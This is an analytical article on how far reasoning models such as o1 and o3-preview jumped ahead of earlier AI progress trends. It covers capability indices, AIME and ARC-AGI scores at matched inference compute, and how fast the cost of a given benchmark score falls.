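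One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A program can check millions of whole-number answers to AIME problems with very little compute, but it can't reliably judge whether a short story is engaging. Developers have also worked hard on mathematics and programming, partly because those skills impress people and because customers pay for programming. The three measures that accelerated depend heavily on these two subjects.

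Ease of checking doesn't explain every result, though. Reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, a visual physics test, even though it involves images, as GeoBench does. Several also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions, although GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with more compute.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. These can't be used to compare the long-run speed of progress in different subjects, because, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. A sudden jump in one subject would still be visible.

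A single score can also hide differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model four scores, which predicted results left out of the fit much better than a single score did. ARC-AGI mainly measured one of the four skills and FrontierMath another, so a model could improve greatly on one benchmark without improving as much on the other. The four scores are still uncertain, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a result. Repeated runs produced the same four skills only after the researchers assumed that new models usually improve on older ones in the same family.

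The ECI is therefore best read as a measure of performance on the kinds of task that developers publish scores on. Most benchmarks have definite, easily checked answers, and reasoning models should gain most on such tasks. So the lead of one to two years probably overstates the gain on work that is hard to grade.

### When did progress speed up?

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, fitted two connected lines to the 17 record scores between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024. Record scores rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The change came five months before o1-preview was released in September 2024, which is when the acceleration should have begun if reasoning models caused it.

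The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so it ends before o1. The evidence that there is a bend is fairly good but not overwhelming. A standard statistical comparison that penalises extra complexity favours two lines over one by a factor of 5.7.

Ho and colleagues also found a break in about April 2024, when the rate rose by a factor of 1.95. This adds little independent support, since the two analyses use the same method and much of the same data. Their detection procedure also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

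#### An effect of the method

The early date may come from Epoch AI's requirement that its two trend lines meet, which allowed a change in slope but not a jump. If the real trend jumped in September and then rose faster, two connected lines could fit it only by changing slope earlier.

The lines from September 2026 show how large this effect could be. They are 4.7 points apart on 12 September 2024, and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year. If extended backwards, they meet about 0.6 years earlier (4.7 ÷ 7.8), in early February 2024. A fit that forces the lines to meet could therefore put the change in spring even if it happened in autumn. The two-line model doesn't settle the date either, because Epoch AI decided in advance which models belonged to each line.

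#### Faster progress in conventional models

It is also possible that progress really sped up before o1. The record rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out on 29 February 2024. Conventional models gained another 11.1 points over the next year, ending with GPT-4.5 (arithmetic). That is much closer to the reasoning models' 14 points a year than to the earlier pace.

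Developers used more reinforcement learning after the initial training and, at around the same time, let models spend more computation on each answer. Some of this could have improved conventional models before any company sold a model that wrote long chains of thought.

The case for an early change has two weaknesses. First, the flat first year depends on GPT-4's score, which is uncertain. With the June version's score of 121.92, the rate up to Claude 3 Opus would have been 4.8 points a year instead of 0.3. Second, conventional models released after o1 may have learned from reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was partly trained on the outputs of an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

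The cleanest evidence is the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released before o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.5 points higher less than four months later, a rate of 11.4 points a year. But varying Claude 3 Opus's score across its 90% interval gives a gain of anywhere from 1.1 to 7.9 points.

#### Other explanations

METR's time horizon is a partial check on the date. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in that measure in October 2024, which fits the arrival of reasoning models better than April does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* warns against treating the two measures as independent confirmations. People design benchmarks in response to the models they have, so the same measurement flaw could make both measures appear to accelerate.

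AI systems helping to build their successors probably did not cause the change. In a forum comment, Matheus Popst argues that it came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were speeding up researchers at the leading companies. He also suggests that the change could be temporary, because developers were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base. There was no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the latest model to set a record in Epoch AI's September data, scored 162.5, compared with 162.0 on the fitted line for that date.

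The scores make a single steady trend unlikely, but they aren't good enough to distinguish a step in September from a gradual acceleration that began in spring. An earlier acceleration would make the jump smaller. If conventional models were already improving by 11 points a year when o1-mini came out, o1-mini was only 0.4 years ahead of them and the full o1 was 0.6 years ahead (arithmetic).

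## How much of the jump remains when compute per task is held fixed?

o1 and o3 spent far more computation on each answer than the models they beat. In ARC Prize's tests, o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per ARC puzzle and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 0.3 minutes, although their semi-private scores were only four points apart. Part of the jump could therefore come from the larger budget, and an older model might also have scored higher with more compute.

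A score depends on when a model came out and on its inference compute per task. Each compute budget has its own trend, such as the best score achievable for one cent per problem or for ten dollars. AI Impacts' formula works for any of these trends if the last record, the new score and the prior rate all come from the same budget. The original AIME and ARC-AGI counts don't meet this condition, because they compare short answers from conventional models with the long chains of thought of o1 and o3. Chollet and colleagues argue that a score now describes a method at a given compute budget, since any method that searches for answers can score higher by searching longer.

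One can equalise compute per task by giving the older model more or by restricting the reasoning model to what the older one used, and the two methods give very different results. On AIME, o1 is still 10.6 years ahead of the percentage-point trend if GPT-4o gets 64 attempts at each problem, but only about 1.6 years ahead if o1 has to answer after very little thinking (the arithmetic is explained below).

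### What counts as the same budget

Researchers can match two models on tokens, samples, computation or price, but models matched on one often differ on another. ARC Prize measured about 6,000 tokens per puzzle for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 7,000 for o1 at its low setting. R1 scored 15.8% and o1 scored 20.5%. This is a fair comparison by tokens but not by price, because R1 cost $0.06 per puzzle and o1 cost $0.43.

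Token counts don't account for model size, and a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. Sample counts are cruder still, because samples vary widely in length. One sample from a conventional model may be a few hundred tokens long, while each of o3-preview's six attempts at a puzzle averaged about 56,000 (calculated). Price partly reflects model size, but it also includes the company's profit margin and the cost of reading the prompt.

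Reasoning models can still score higher at the same price. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) lists two xAI models that cost almost the same per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Grok 3, a conventional model, scored 5.5% for $0.0093. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% for $0.0099 at its low setting. That is an 11-point gain, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 14% a year earlier without reasoning training.

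### More attempts for conventional models

In OpenAI's tests, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%, which is equivalent to solving about four of the year's 30 problems. That 4.1-point gain is only about 6% of the 65.1-point gap between GPT-4o's and o1's single-attempt scores.

OpenAI's announcement gives no token counts, so 64 GPT-4o attempts and one o1 attempt may not have used the same number of tokens. In a comparable pair of Anthropic models, the reasoning model produced up to 30 times as much output as the conventional one. If the ratio between o1 and GPT-4o was similar, the 64 GPT-4o attempts used more tokens in total than the one o1 attempt.

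Voting doesn't help much on problems that a model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model always gives one of two answers to a problem, one right and one wrong. If it gives the right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among three attempts is right 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right about 98% of the time. At 40%, the vote among 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Using a similar mathematical model, *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) finds that voting consistently improves a score only if the language model gets most problems right more than half the time.

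Voting succeeds more easily on AIME, because wrong answers can be spread over a thousand numbers and the right answer only has to be the most common one. But scores level off because, with enough votes, the most common answer to each problem stops changing, and more attempts make no difference.

*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found the same levelling off in other models. It gave five conventional models up to 256 attempts per problem on MATH, AIME and a science test, and compared them with reasoning models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was compared with a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's reasoning. Simple voting usually did better than having the models grade, revise or combine their own answers. Even with about ten times as much inference compute, the conventional models stayed below the reasoning models. A conventional model was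 sometimes as good a choice, but only at very small compute budgets.

Part of the difficulty is selecting the right answer from 256. Wang and colleagues did not use a separately trained program to select it, and they acknowledge that using one might let conventional models close more of the gap.

### Thousands of programs per ARC puzzle

Choosing among candidate solutions is much easier on ARC-AGI because every puzzle includes solved examples. These rule out any program that fails one of them, and a program that solves them all has a good chance of solving the test grid.

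Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, used this to get far more out of GPT-4o. For each puzzle, he gave the model the grids as images and text, along with worked examples he had written by hand. The system then took four steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 Python programs that might solve the puzzle.
2. A computer ran the programs on the puzzle's solved examples.
3. GPT-4o tried to repair the 12 most promising failures, which produced about 3,000 more programs.
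4. The programs that got every example right voted on the answer, and the system submitted the top three.

It solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public evaluation set, or 48% when limited to two answers per puzzle. GPT-4o alone had scored 9% on the public set.

Before the repair step, each doubling of the number of programs added about 3 percentage points to the score. Unlike on AIME, the scores didn't level off, but further gains quickly become expensive. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million programs per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues estimated that 85% would take about 100 million, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

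The whole project cost about $40,000 in fees to OpenAI, including failed experiments. The official entry had to stay within a $10,000 limit, which works out to $20 for each of the 500 public and semi-private puzzles. According to ARC Prize, it used 2,048 programs per puzzle and scored 43% on the semi-private set. In January 2025, ARC Prize put o3-preview's cost at $20 per puzzle, so GPT-4o scored 43% and o3-preview 75.7% at roughly the same cost per puzzle.

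GPT-4o probably used more tokens per puzzle than o3-preview, which used 335,000. Dividing 335,000 tokens among the 2,048 programs GPT-4o wrote would leave about 164 for each, too few for a program and the reasoning that leads to it.

Greenblatt's result prompted Berman to see how much further he could push such models, as he describes in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*. His system scored 53.6%. It may match o3-preview more closely on tokens as well as price, since 335,000 tokens divided among its 500 programs is 670 each.

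In ARC Prize's announcement of o3-preview's result, Chollet wrote that nobody could "throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He meant training a larger model of the same kind. But extra compute at answer time raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, more than half the way to o3-preview's score.

Some of that improvement came from Greenblatt's work. His first prompt would have needed an estimated 43,000 programs per puzzle to reach 37%, a score his improved prompts reached with about 5,000. Without the repair step, reaching 50% would have taken about 100,000 programs instead of 8,000. One commenter argued that a person had devised the method and merely handed part of the work to GPT-4o. Greenblatt replied that giving someone examples and many tries isn't doing the thinking for them. Even if he is right, GPT-4o could not have scored 43% just by running longer.

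### Less thinking for reasoning models

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of the model's AIME score at different amounts of test-time compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates from the chart that o1 scored about 20% at the smallest compute budget, only 11 points above GPT-4o's 9.3%. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so even that budget may be larger than the one GPT-4o used.

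Anthropic's models provide a better-documented comparison. Anthropic probably built Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of thought. Epoch AI found that even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5. Extended thinking increased its output by a further factor of 10 to 20.

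The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), used Epoch AI's data to estimate how Claude 3.7 would have scored if it had written only as much as Claude 3.5. For each test, he plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the logarithm of its output tokens, drew a line through them, and extended it back to Claude 3.5's token count. The gain at equal tokens is the line's value at that point minus Claude 3.5's score.

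| Test | Gain at equal tokens | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |

At the rates of progress before o1, 4 points on Mock AIME works out to about nine months of progress, and 6 points on MATH Level 5 to about eleven weeks. The Mock AIME split is the least reliable because it relies on a straight line, which can't continue to 0%. When Ord used curves instead, the gain at equal tokens was still much smaller than the gain from longer thinking.

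Interrupting a model's reasoning has a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues stopped reasoning models early and made them answer immediately, the models' scores eventually fell to the level of conventional models. But this may underestimate what a reasoning model could do with a small budget. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model attempted AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It was right in 96.5% of the attempts where it finished reasoning, but in only 11.5% of those where it ran out of tokens. A problem's position in the exam, a rough guide to its difficulty, explained less than a fifth of the variation in whether the model finished. A model trained to finish within the limit might score much higher.

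The developers' own settings limit how long a model thinks on ARC-AGI-1. o1 scored 20.5% with 7,000 tokens per puzzle and 35% with 22,000. At the low setting, ARC Prize measured 41% for the released o3 and 21% for o4-mini. The costs it published with those scores, $1.22 and $0.05, are for the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

ARC Prize later tested the released o3 at its high setting, and it scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of $0.50 per puzzle. o1 had scored 35% at $1.31 per puzzle, so o3's higher score did not depend on a higher price. But the two costs are based on price lists from about five months apart, so o3 may not have used less computation.

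All of these settings use more compute than a conventional model does. An ARC grid has at most 900 cells, so a conventional model can write out its answer in no more than a few thousand tokens. Even in ARC Prize's smallest run, on the public puzzles, o3-preview used about 278,000 tokens per puzzle (by calculation). How it would score with only as much compute as GPT-4o uses is unknown.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to Ord's way of dividing the gain. Its *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a new model does better at the same low fraction, Redwood does not attribute the gain to extra spending, even if the model writes more tokens. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle, and the released o3 cost a tenth of that, so much of its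 gain could count as an improvement in the model by this standard. In contrast, o3-preview cost $20 per puzzle, more than a person.

### The counts at a matched budget

The AIME scores show why the answer depends so much on which model's budget one changes.

| Model | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% (one attempt) | 13.4% (vote among 64) |
| o1 | about 20% (least thinking) | 74.4% (one attempt with full thinking) |

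More compute without o1's training added 4 points, and o1's training without the extra compute added about 11. Together they added 65, so about 50 points required both. Assigning those 50 points to training or compute alone makes little sense, because the training made the extra compute useful.

The following table gives the corresponding number of years in percentage points. All leads are calculated.

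| Change of budget | Scores compared | Original lead | Lead at the new budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME: 64 attempts for GPT-4o | 13.4% and 74.4% | 11.3 years | 10.6 years |
| AIME: least thinking for o1 | 9.3% and about 20% | 11.3 years | 1.6 years |
| ARC-AGI-1: 2,048 programs for GPT-4o | 43% and 75.7% | 56.0 years | 2.4 years |
| ARC-AGI-1: up to 500 programs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6% and 75.7% | 17.1 years | 1.1 years |
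| ARC-AGI-1: GPT-4o's budget for o3-preview | 5% and unknown | 56.0 years | unknown |

The AIME rows use the Mock AIME rate of 5.59 points a year, which comes from single attempts. That rate suits the row in which o1 thinks least, but the row with 64 attempts should use a trend in voted scores, which are missing for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. If voting had multiplied their scores by 1.44, as it did GPT-4o's, the prior rate would be 8.1 points a year and o1 would be 7.2 years ahead instead of 10.6. In log-odds, o1's original lead of 1.5 years falls to 1.2 when GPT-4o gets more attempts and to 0.1 when o1 thinks least (all calculated figures).

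The ARC-AGI rows assume that GPT-3 would have scored 0% in 2020 even with $20 per puzzle. For GPT-4o, the rate is then 43 points in four years:

(75.7 − 43) / 10.75 − 0.6 = 2.4 years (arithmetic)

If GPT-3 would have scored higher, progress was slower and o3-preview's lead is longer. GPT-3 would have needed to score about 31% (calculated) for the lead to exceed ten years. That is hard to believe, since Icecuber, that year's winning program, scored only 17% on the semi-private set.

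Giving the older models more compute removes most of o3-preview's lead on ARC-AGI but little of o1's lead on AIME. This is probably because a computer can test programs on an ARC puzzle's examples, while AIME problems include nothing a model can check its answer against.

### The gain measured in training compute

Epoch AI measured the effect of reasoning in a different way. Its compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an older model's training compute would have to grow to match the new model's score. Epoch AI calculated it in four steps:

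1. Collect the training compute and test scores of a family of conventional models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from training compute.
3. Find the reasoning model's score on the curve and read off the training compute that a conventional model would need to reach it.
4. Divide that amount by the training compute of the reasoning model's conventional counterpart.

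In an invented example, GPT-4o scores 50% and the curve shows that ten times its training compute would give 80%. If o1 scores 80%, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. Near the top of the curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences in compute. If the curve is a straight line in log-odds, a score of 94% would give a gain of 97, and 96% would give 196.

Epoch AI applied the method to GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME. On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Across the tests and pairs of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, so nearly all the gain came from better methods and longer thinking.

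The estimate is rough because Epoch AI had few models to fit and had to guess which conventional model each reasoning model came from. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The method may also underestimate the gain, because newer conventional models improved partly through better training methods. The curve includes that improvement in the effect of compute, which makes compute look more effective than it was.

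Converting the gain to years requires the growth rate of training compute:

discontinuity size = ln(compute-equivalent gain) / ln(yearly growth factor) − years elapsed

The table applies this to the four months between GPT-4o and o1 under three assumed growth rates. The first results column uses half of the tenfold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about 3.2.

| Assumed growth in training compute | Gain of 3.2 | Gain of 10 | Gain of 100 |
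|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 0.7 years | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 4 times a year | 0.5 years | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 times a year | 0.4 years | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |

All of these results are arithmetic. A tenfold gain would put o1 more than ten years ahead only if training compute had been growing by less than 25% a year. For a hundredfold gain, the limit is 56%. Improvements in training methods shorten the lead further. If training compute grew fourfold each year and better methods made it twice as effective, a tenfold gain would be worth only 0.8 years.

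The tenfold gain includes the benefit of longer thinking, so it does not hold inference compute fixed. To separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first without extended thinking and then with it. The two effects were roughly equal, which gives the factor of 3.2. Ord points out that Claude 3.7 wrote about twice as much as Claude 3.5 even without extended thinking. Part of the gain that Epoch AI attributes to training therefore comes from longer output, and at equal tokens the lead would be shorter than the table's 0.4 to 0.7 years.

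## How does the count change when compute per task is allowed to grow?

The highest scores for o1 and o3-preview came from runs with much larger budgets than those counted so far. OpenAI ran o1 1,000 times on each AIME problem, which raised its score from 74% to 93%. ARC Prize ran o3-preview with 1,024 samples per ARC-AGI puzzle instead of 6, which raised its score from 75.7% to 87.5%. In percentage points, these gains put the models another one to nine years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on the test and the comparison systems (arithmetic). But within a year, OpenAI was selling a model that scored higher than o3-preview's 1,024-sample run and cost less per puzzle than its 6-sample run.

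### What each tenfold increase bought

Budgets differ by such large factors that it is easiest to compare the gain from each tenfold increase:

gain per tenfold increase = (new score − old score) / log₁₀(budget ratio)

For example, a majority vote among 64 attempts raised o1's AIME score by 9 points, to 83%. Going from one attempt to 64 is 1.8 tenfold increases (log₁₀(64) ≈ 1.8), so each tenfold increase added 5.0 points on average. The last two columns of the table are calculated values.

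| Model and test | Larger budget | Score | Points per tenfold | Log-odds per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, AIME | About 100 times as much thinking in one attempt | About 20% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 |
| o1, AIME | 64 attempts, majority vote | 74% to 83% | 5.0 | 0.30 |
| o1, AIME | 1,000 attempts, ranked by a second program | 74% to 93% | 6.3 | 0.51 |
| o3-preview, ARC-AGI-1 | 172 times the compute | 75.7% to 87.5% | 5.3 | 0.36 |
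| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's system, 38 times the price | 31% to 54% | 14.5 | 0.61 |

The first row uses Ord's reading of OpenAI's unlabelled chart, as Epoch AI reports it. The last row uses costs from Chollet and colleagues, who give $0.81 per puzzle for Gemini 3 Pro alone and $31 when run inside Poetiq's system.

Longer thinking helped o1 far more than additional attempts did, probably because a model can build on or correct its earlier steps within one attempt, while separate attempts start from scratch.

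Measured in log-odds, voting helped older models about as much as it helped o1. In OpenAI's tests, 64 votes added 4.1 points for GPT-4o, 12.1 for o1-preview and 8.9 for o1. These gains convert to 0.41, 0.49 and 0.54 in log-odds, so most of the difference in points comes from the models' different starting scores. Voting helped o1 much less on the science test GPQA Diamond, where it raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

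More attempts help most when there is a way to pick out the good ones. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and used test cases and a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, compared with 156 when submissions were chosen at random. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points without a selection strategy, above the gold-medal threshold.

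A constant gain per tenfold increase in compute also means that costs rise exponentially. If o3-preview had kept gaining 5.3 points per tenfold increase, solving the remaining 12.5% of the puzzles would have taken another 230-fold increase. At ARC Prize's current cost estimate, that works out to more than $1 million per puzzle. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that brute force can also produce a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's chart gives little evidence of how much better.

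### The years added to the count

Using the Mock AIME rate and GPT-4o's 12%, o1's best score gives

(93 − 12) / 5.59 − 0.33 = 14.2 years (arithmetic)

That is 3.4 years more than its single-attempt score gives. The table lists the leads at both budgets, calculated with the same trends as before.

| Trend before the result | Larger-budget result | Lead in points, smaller budget | Lead in points, larger budget | Lead in log-odds, smaller budget | Lead in log-odds, larger budget |
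|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | o1, 64 votes, 83% | 10.8 years | 12.4 years | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Mock AIME | o1, 1,000 ranked attempts, 93% | 10.8 years | 14.2 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| ARC, GPT-3 to GPT-4o | o3-preview, 87.5% | 56.0 years | 65.4 years | – | – |
| ARC, GPT-4 to GPT-4o | o3-preview, 87.5% | 26.9 years | 31.5 years | 4.4 years | 5.4 years |
| ARC, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-preview, 87.5% | 6.0 years | 7.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
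| ARC, any program | o3-preview, 87.5% | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |

The larger budget does not move any of these leads across the ten-year line. The choice of trend matters much more. The 11.8-point gain on ARC-AGI-1 adds 9.4 years to the lead under the slowest trend and 1.2 years under the fastest. The gain is also uncertain because the test had only 100 puzzles. Its standard error is about 5.4 points if the two runs are independent, though probably smaller because both used the same puzzles. The score on the 400 public puzzles also rose, from 82.8% to 91.5%, which confirms that the larger budget helped.

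These leads compare o1's and o3-preview's scores at large compute budgets with older models' scores from single attempts. If GPT-4o's AIME answers are also chosen by a vote over 64 attempts, and voting would have raised earlier models' scores in the same proportion, we calculate that o1's voted score is 8.3 years ahead instead of 12.4.

### What the two ARC runs cost

The estimated price of the two o3-preview runs has changed by a factor of ten, although the number of tokens they used has not changed. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to use another model's price to estimate the cost.

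| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | 6 samples, per puzzle | 1,024 samples, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 (arithmetic) | About $20 | About $3,000 |
| March 2025 | About $600 (arithmetic) | About $200 | About $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Knoop told TechCrunch, in a report reprinted by BusinessGhana, that o1-pro's price was closer to o3's true cost because of the amount of compute o1-pro used when answering. He described it as a proxy to use until OpenAI announced o3's price. ARC Prize now uses the price of o3-pro.

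One row in the current table seems to use the old price. ARC Prize lists the six-sample run on the public puzzles at $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or $167 per puzzle. That is about $600 per million tokens, while the other three rows use $80. At $80, the run would have cost about $22 per puzzle. The table therefore lists the larger run on the public puzzles at only 11 times the cost of the six-sample run, although it used 86 times as many tokens.

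Whether o3-preview met ARC Prize's $10,000 limit depends on the price used. Its six-sample runs on both sets used 144.5 million tokens. Multiplying that by each price gives a cost of about $8,700 at the first, $87,000 at the second and $11,600 at the third.

Claims about falling prices can go wrong in the same way. *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year* (Ghauri, 2025) compares about $200 per puzzle for o3-preview, which scored 75%, with $0.67 for GPT-5.1. If o3-preview cost $26 per puzzle instead, dividing by $0.67 gives a 39-fold drop.

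### Converting compute into years

When the price of a given level of performance falls steadily, a larger budget buys that performance early. The time gained is

years = ln(budget ratio) / ln(yearly fall in price)

Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The 1,024-sample run used 172 times the compute of the six-sample run, so matching its performance at the six-sample run's price should take about 3.2 years at the slower rate or 2.2 years at the faster one.

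Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices between April 2024 and November 2025 to estimate how fast the price of reaching a given test score fell. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time, so a model that wrote longer answers counted as more expensive. The estimate included only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The price fell an estimated 11.7-fold a year on Mock AIME (90% interval 5.3 to 25.9) and 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (2.4 to 11.5).

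Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI later calculated a slightly faster fall in the cost of reaching a given score, 13-fold per year since 2023. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests, including Mock AIME and FrontierMath. They warn that developers may train models specifically for such tests, and that real users don't constantly switch to the cheapest model.

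Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the list price per token at a given level of capability fell far more slowly, by about 40% (1.7-fold) a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall | Time for a 172-fold fall (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of a given capability | 5- to 10-fold | 2.2–3.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a Mock AIME run at a given score | 11.7-fold | 2.1 years |
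| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a GPQA Diamond run at a given score | 5.3-fold | 3.1 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold | 2.0 years |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | 1.7-fold | 10.1 years |

Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it covers all the models on sale instead of only the cheapest. It also measures price per token, so it misses any saving from models that need fewer tokens for the same answer. When Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task, he could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen, and he withdrew the result in an earlier version. He had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and prices for only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. His results therefore neither confirm nor refute a 13-fold fall.

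The difference between tokens and tasks matters for the expensive ARC run. At Zhu's rate, it would take about ten years for 57 million tokens from an equally capable model to cost as little as the six-sample run. But a newer model has since reached the same score with far fewer tokens.

DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.65 per puzzle. OpenAI released the model in December 2025, within a year of announcing o3-preview. Based on ARC Prize's current estimate of o3-preview's cost, the price of a score this high had fallen about 390-fold. If the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year, a drop that large would take 2.6 to 3.7 years.

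GPT-5.2 Pro cost less only because it used fewer tokens. Its output cost $168 per million tokens, more than twice the $80 that ARC Prize assumes for o3-preview. At that price, its $11.65 per task would buy at most about 69,000 output tokens, while o3-preview used 57 million per task in its 1,024-sample run and 335,000 in its six-sample run (arithmetic). But OpenAI has not published how GPT-5.2 Pro works, and the higher price per token may cover computation that the token count leaves out.

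Other companies' models were also cheaper. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview matched the 87.5% at an estimated $44.26 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% at $1.47 per puzzle, beating o3-preview's six-sample run at about one eighteenth of the price.

These results suggest that the expensive run was less than a year ahead of models that reached an equal score at an ordinary price. The 65.4 years in the earlier table measure how long conventional models would have needed to reach that score at their old pace. Both figures can be correct if a much faster trend replaced the old one.

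ARC-AGI-1 may exaggerate how quickly prices fall. Developers may have trained their newer models on similar puzzles, and nobody ever paid $4,560 per puzzle for o3-preview. Still, the calculated fall is about 260-fold with the first estimate of $3,000. The cost of matching a new record also seems to fall especially fast at first. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Emberson and Roodman's finding that costs fell by 66% a quarter when a model first reached a new score, and by 32% a quarter two years later. This may be because the first company to reach a score can charge more until competitors catch up.

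### Is the cost of longer thinking temporary?

Ord sees the growth in inference compute as a lasting problem. A company can spread the cost of training a model over all its users, but it pays for a long answer every time somebody asks a question. Ord compared two Claude models at equal token counts and attributed 63% to 92% of the gain from reasoning to longer output. If further progress depends on ever longer answers, the cost of using the best models will keep rising.

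Ord also argued that more reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer thinking. According to Epoch AI, he based this on OpenAI's charts for o1, in which a hundredfold increase in thinking raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in training raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The second rise is roughly half as large, so matching the first would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training.

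Epoch AI agrees that extra thinking is often more efficient than extra training, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's unlabelled charts contain few points and training methods have probably improved since. In one experiment, at much smaller scales than o1's, each tenfold increase in training compute raised scores more than twice as much with a newer reinforcement learning method as with an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small share of the total cost.

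Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost per use falls over time. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about 5.2-fold a year (our calculation). Epoch AI expects limits to this decline, since very small models may never handle complex tasks well and tests may make small models look better than they are.

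Both positions can be right, because an old level of performance can get cheaper while the best available performance gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the highest-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the price of a given score fell.

They also measured how much progress remains if price stays fixed. Among the models that offered the best value, the log-odds of AIME scores rose by 2.6 a year without adjusting for price and by 2.2 with the adjustment, so holding price fixed removed about 15% of the yearly gain. On GPQA Diamond, it removed 48%, reducing the gain from 1.30 to 0.68 (percentages calculated).

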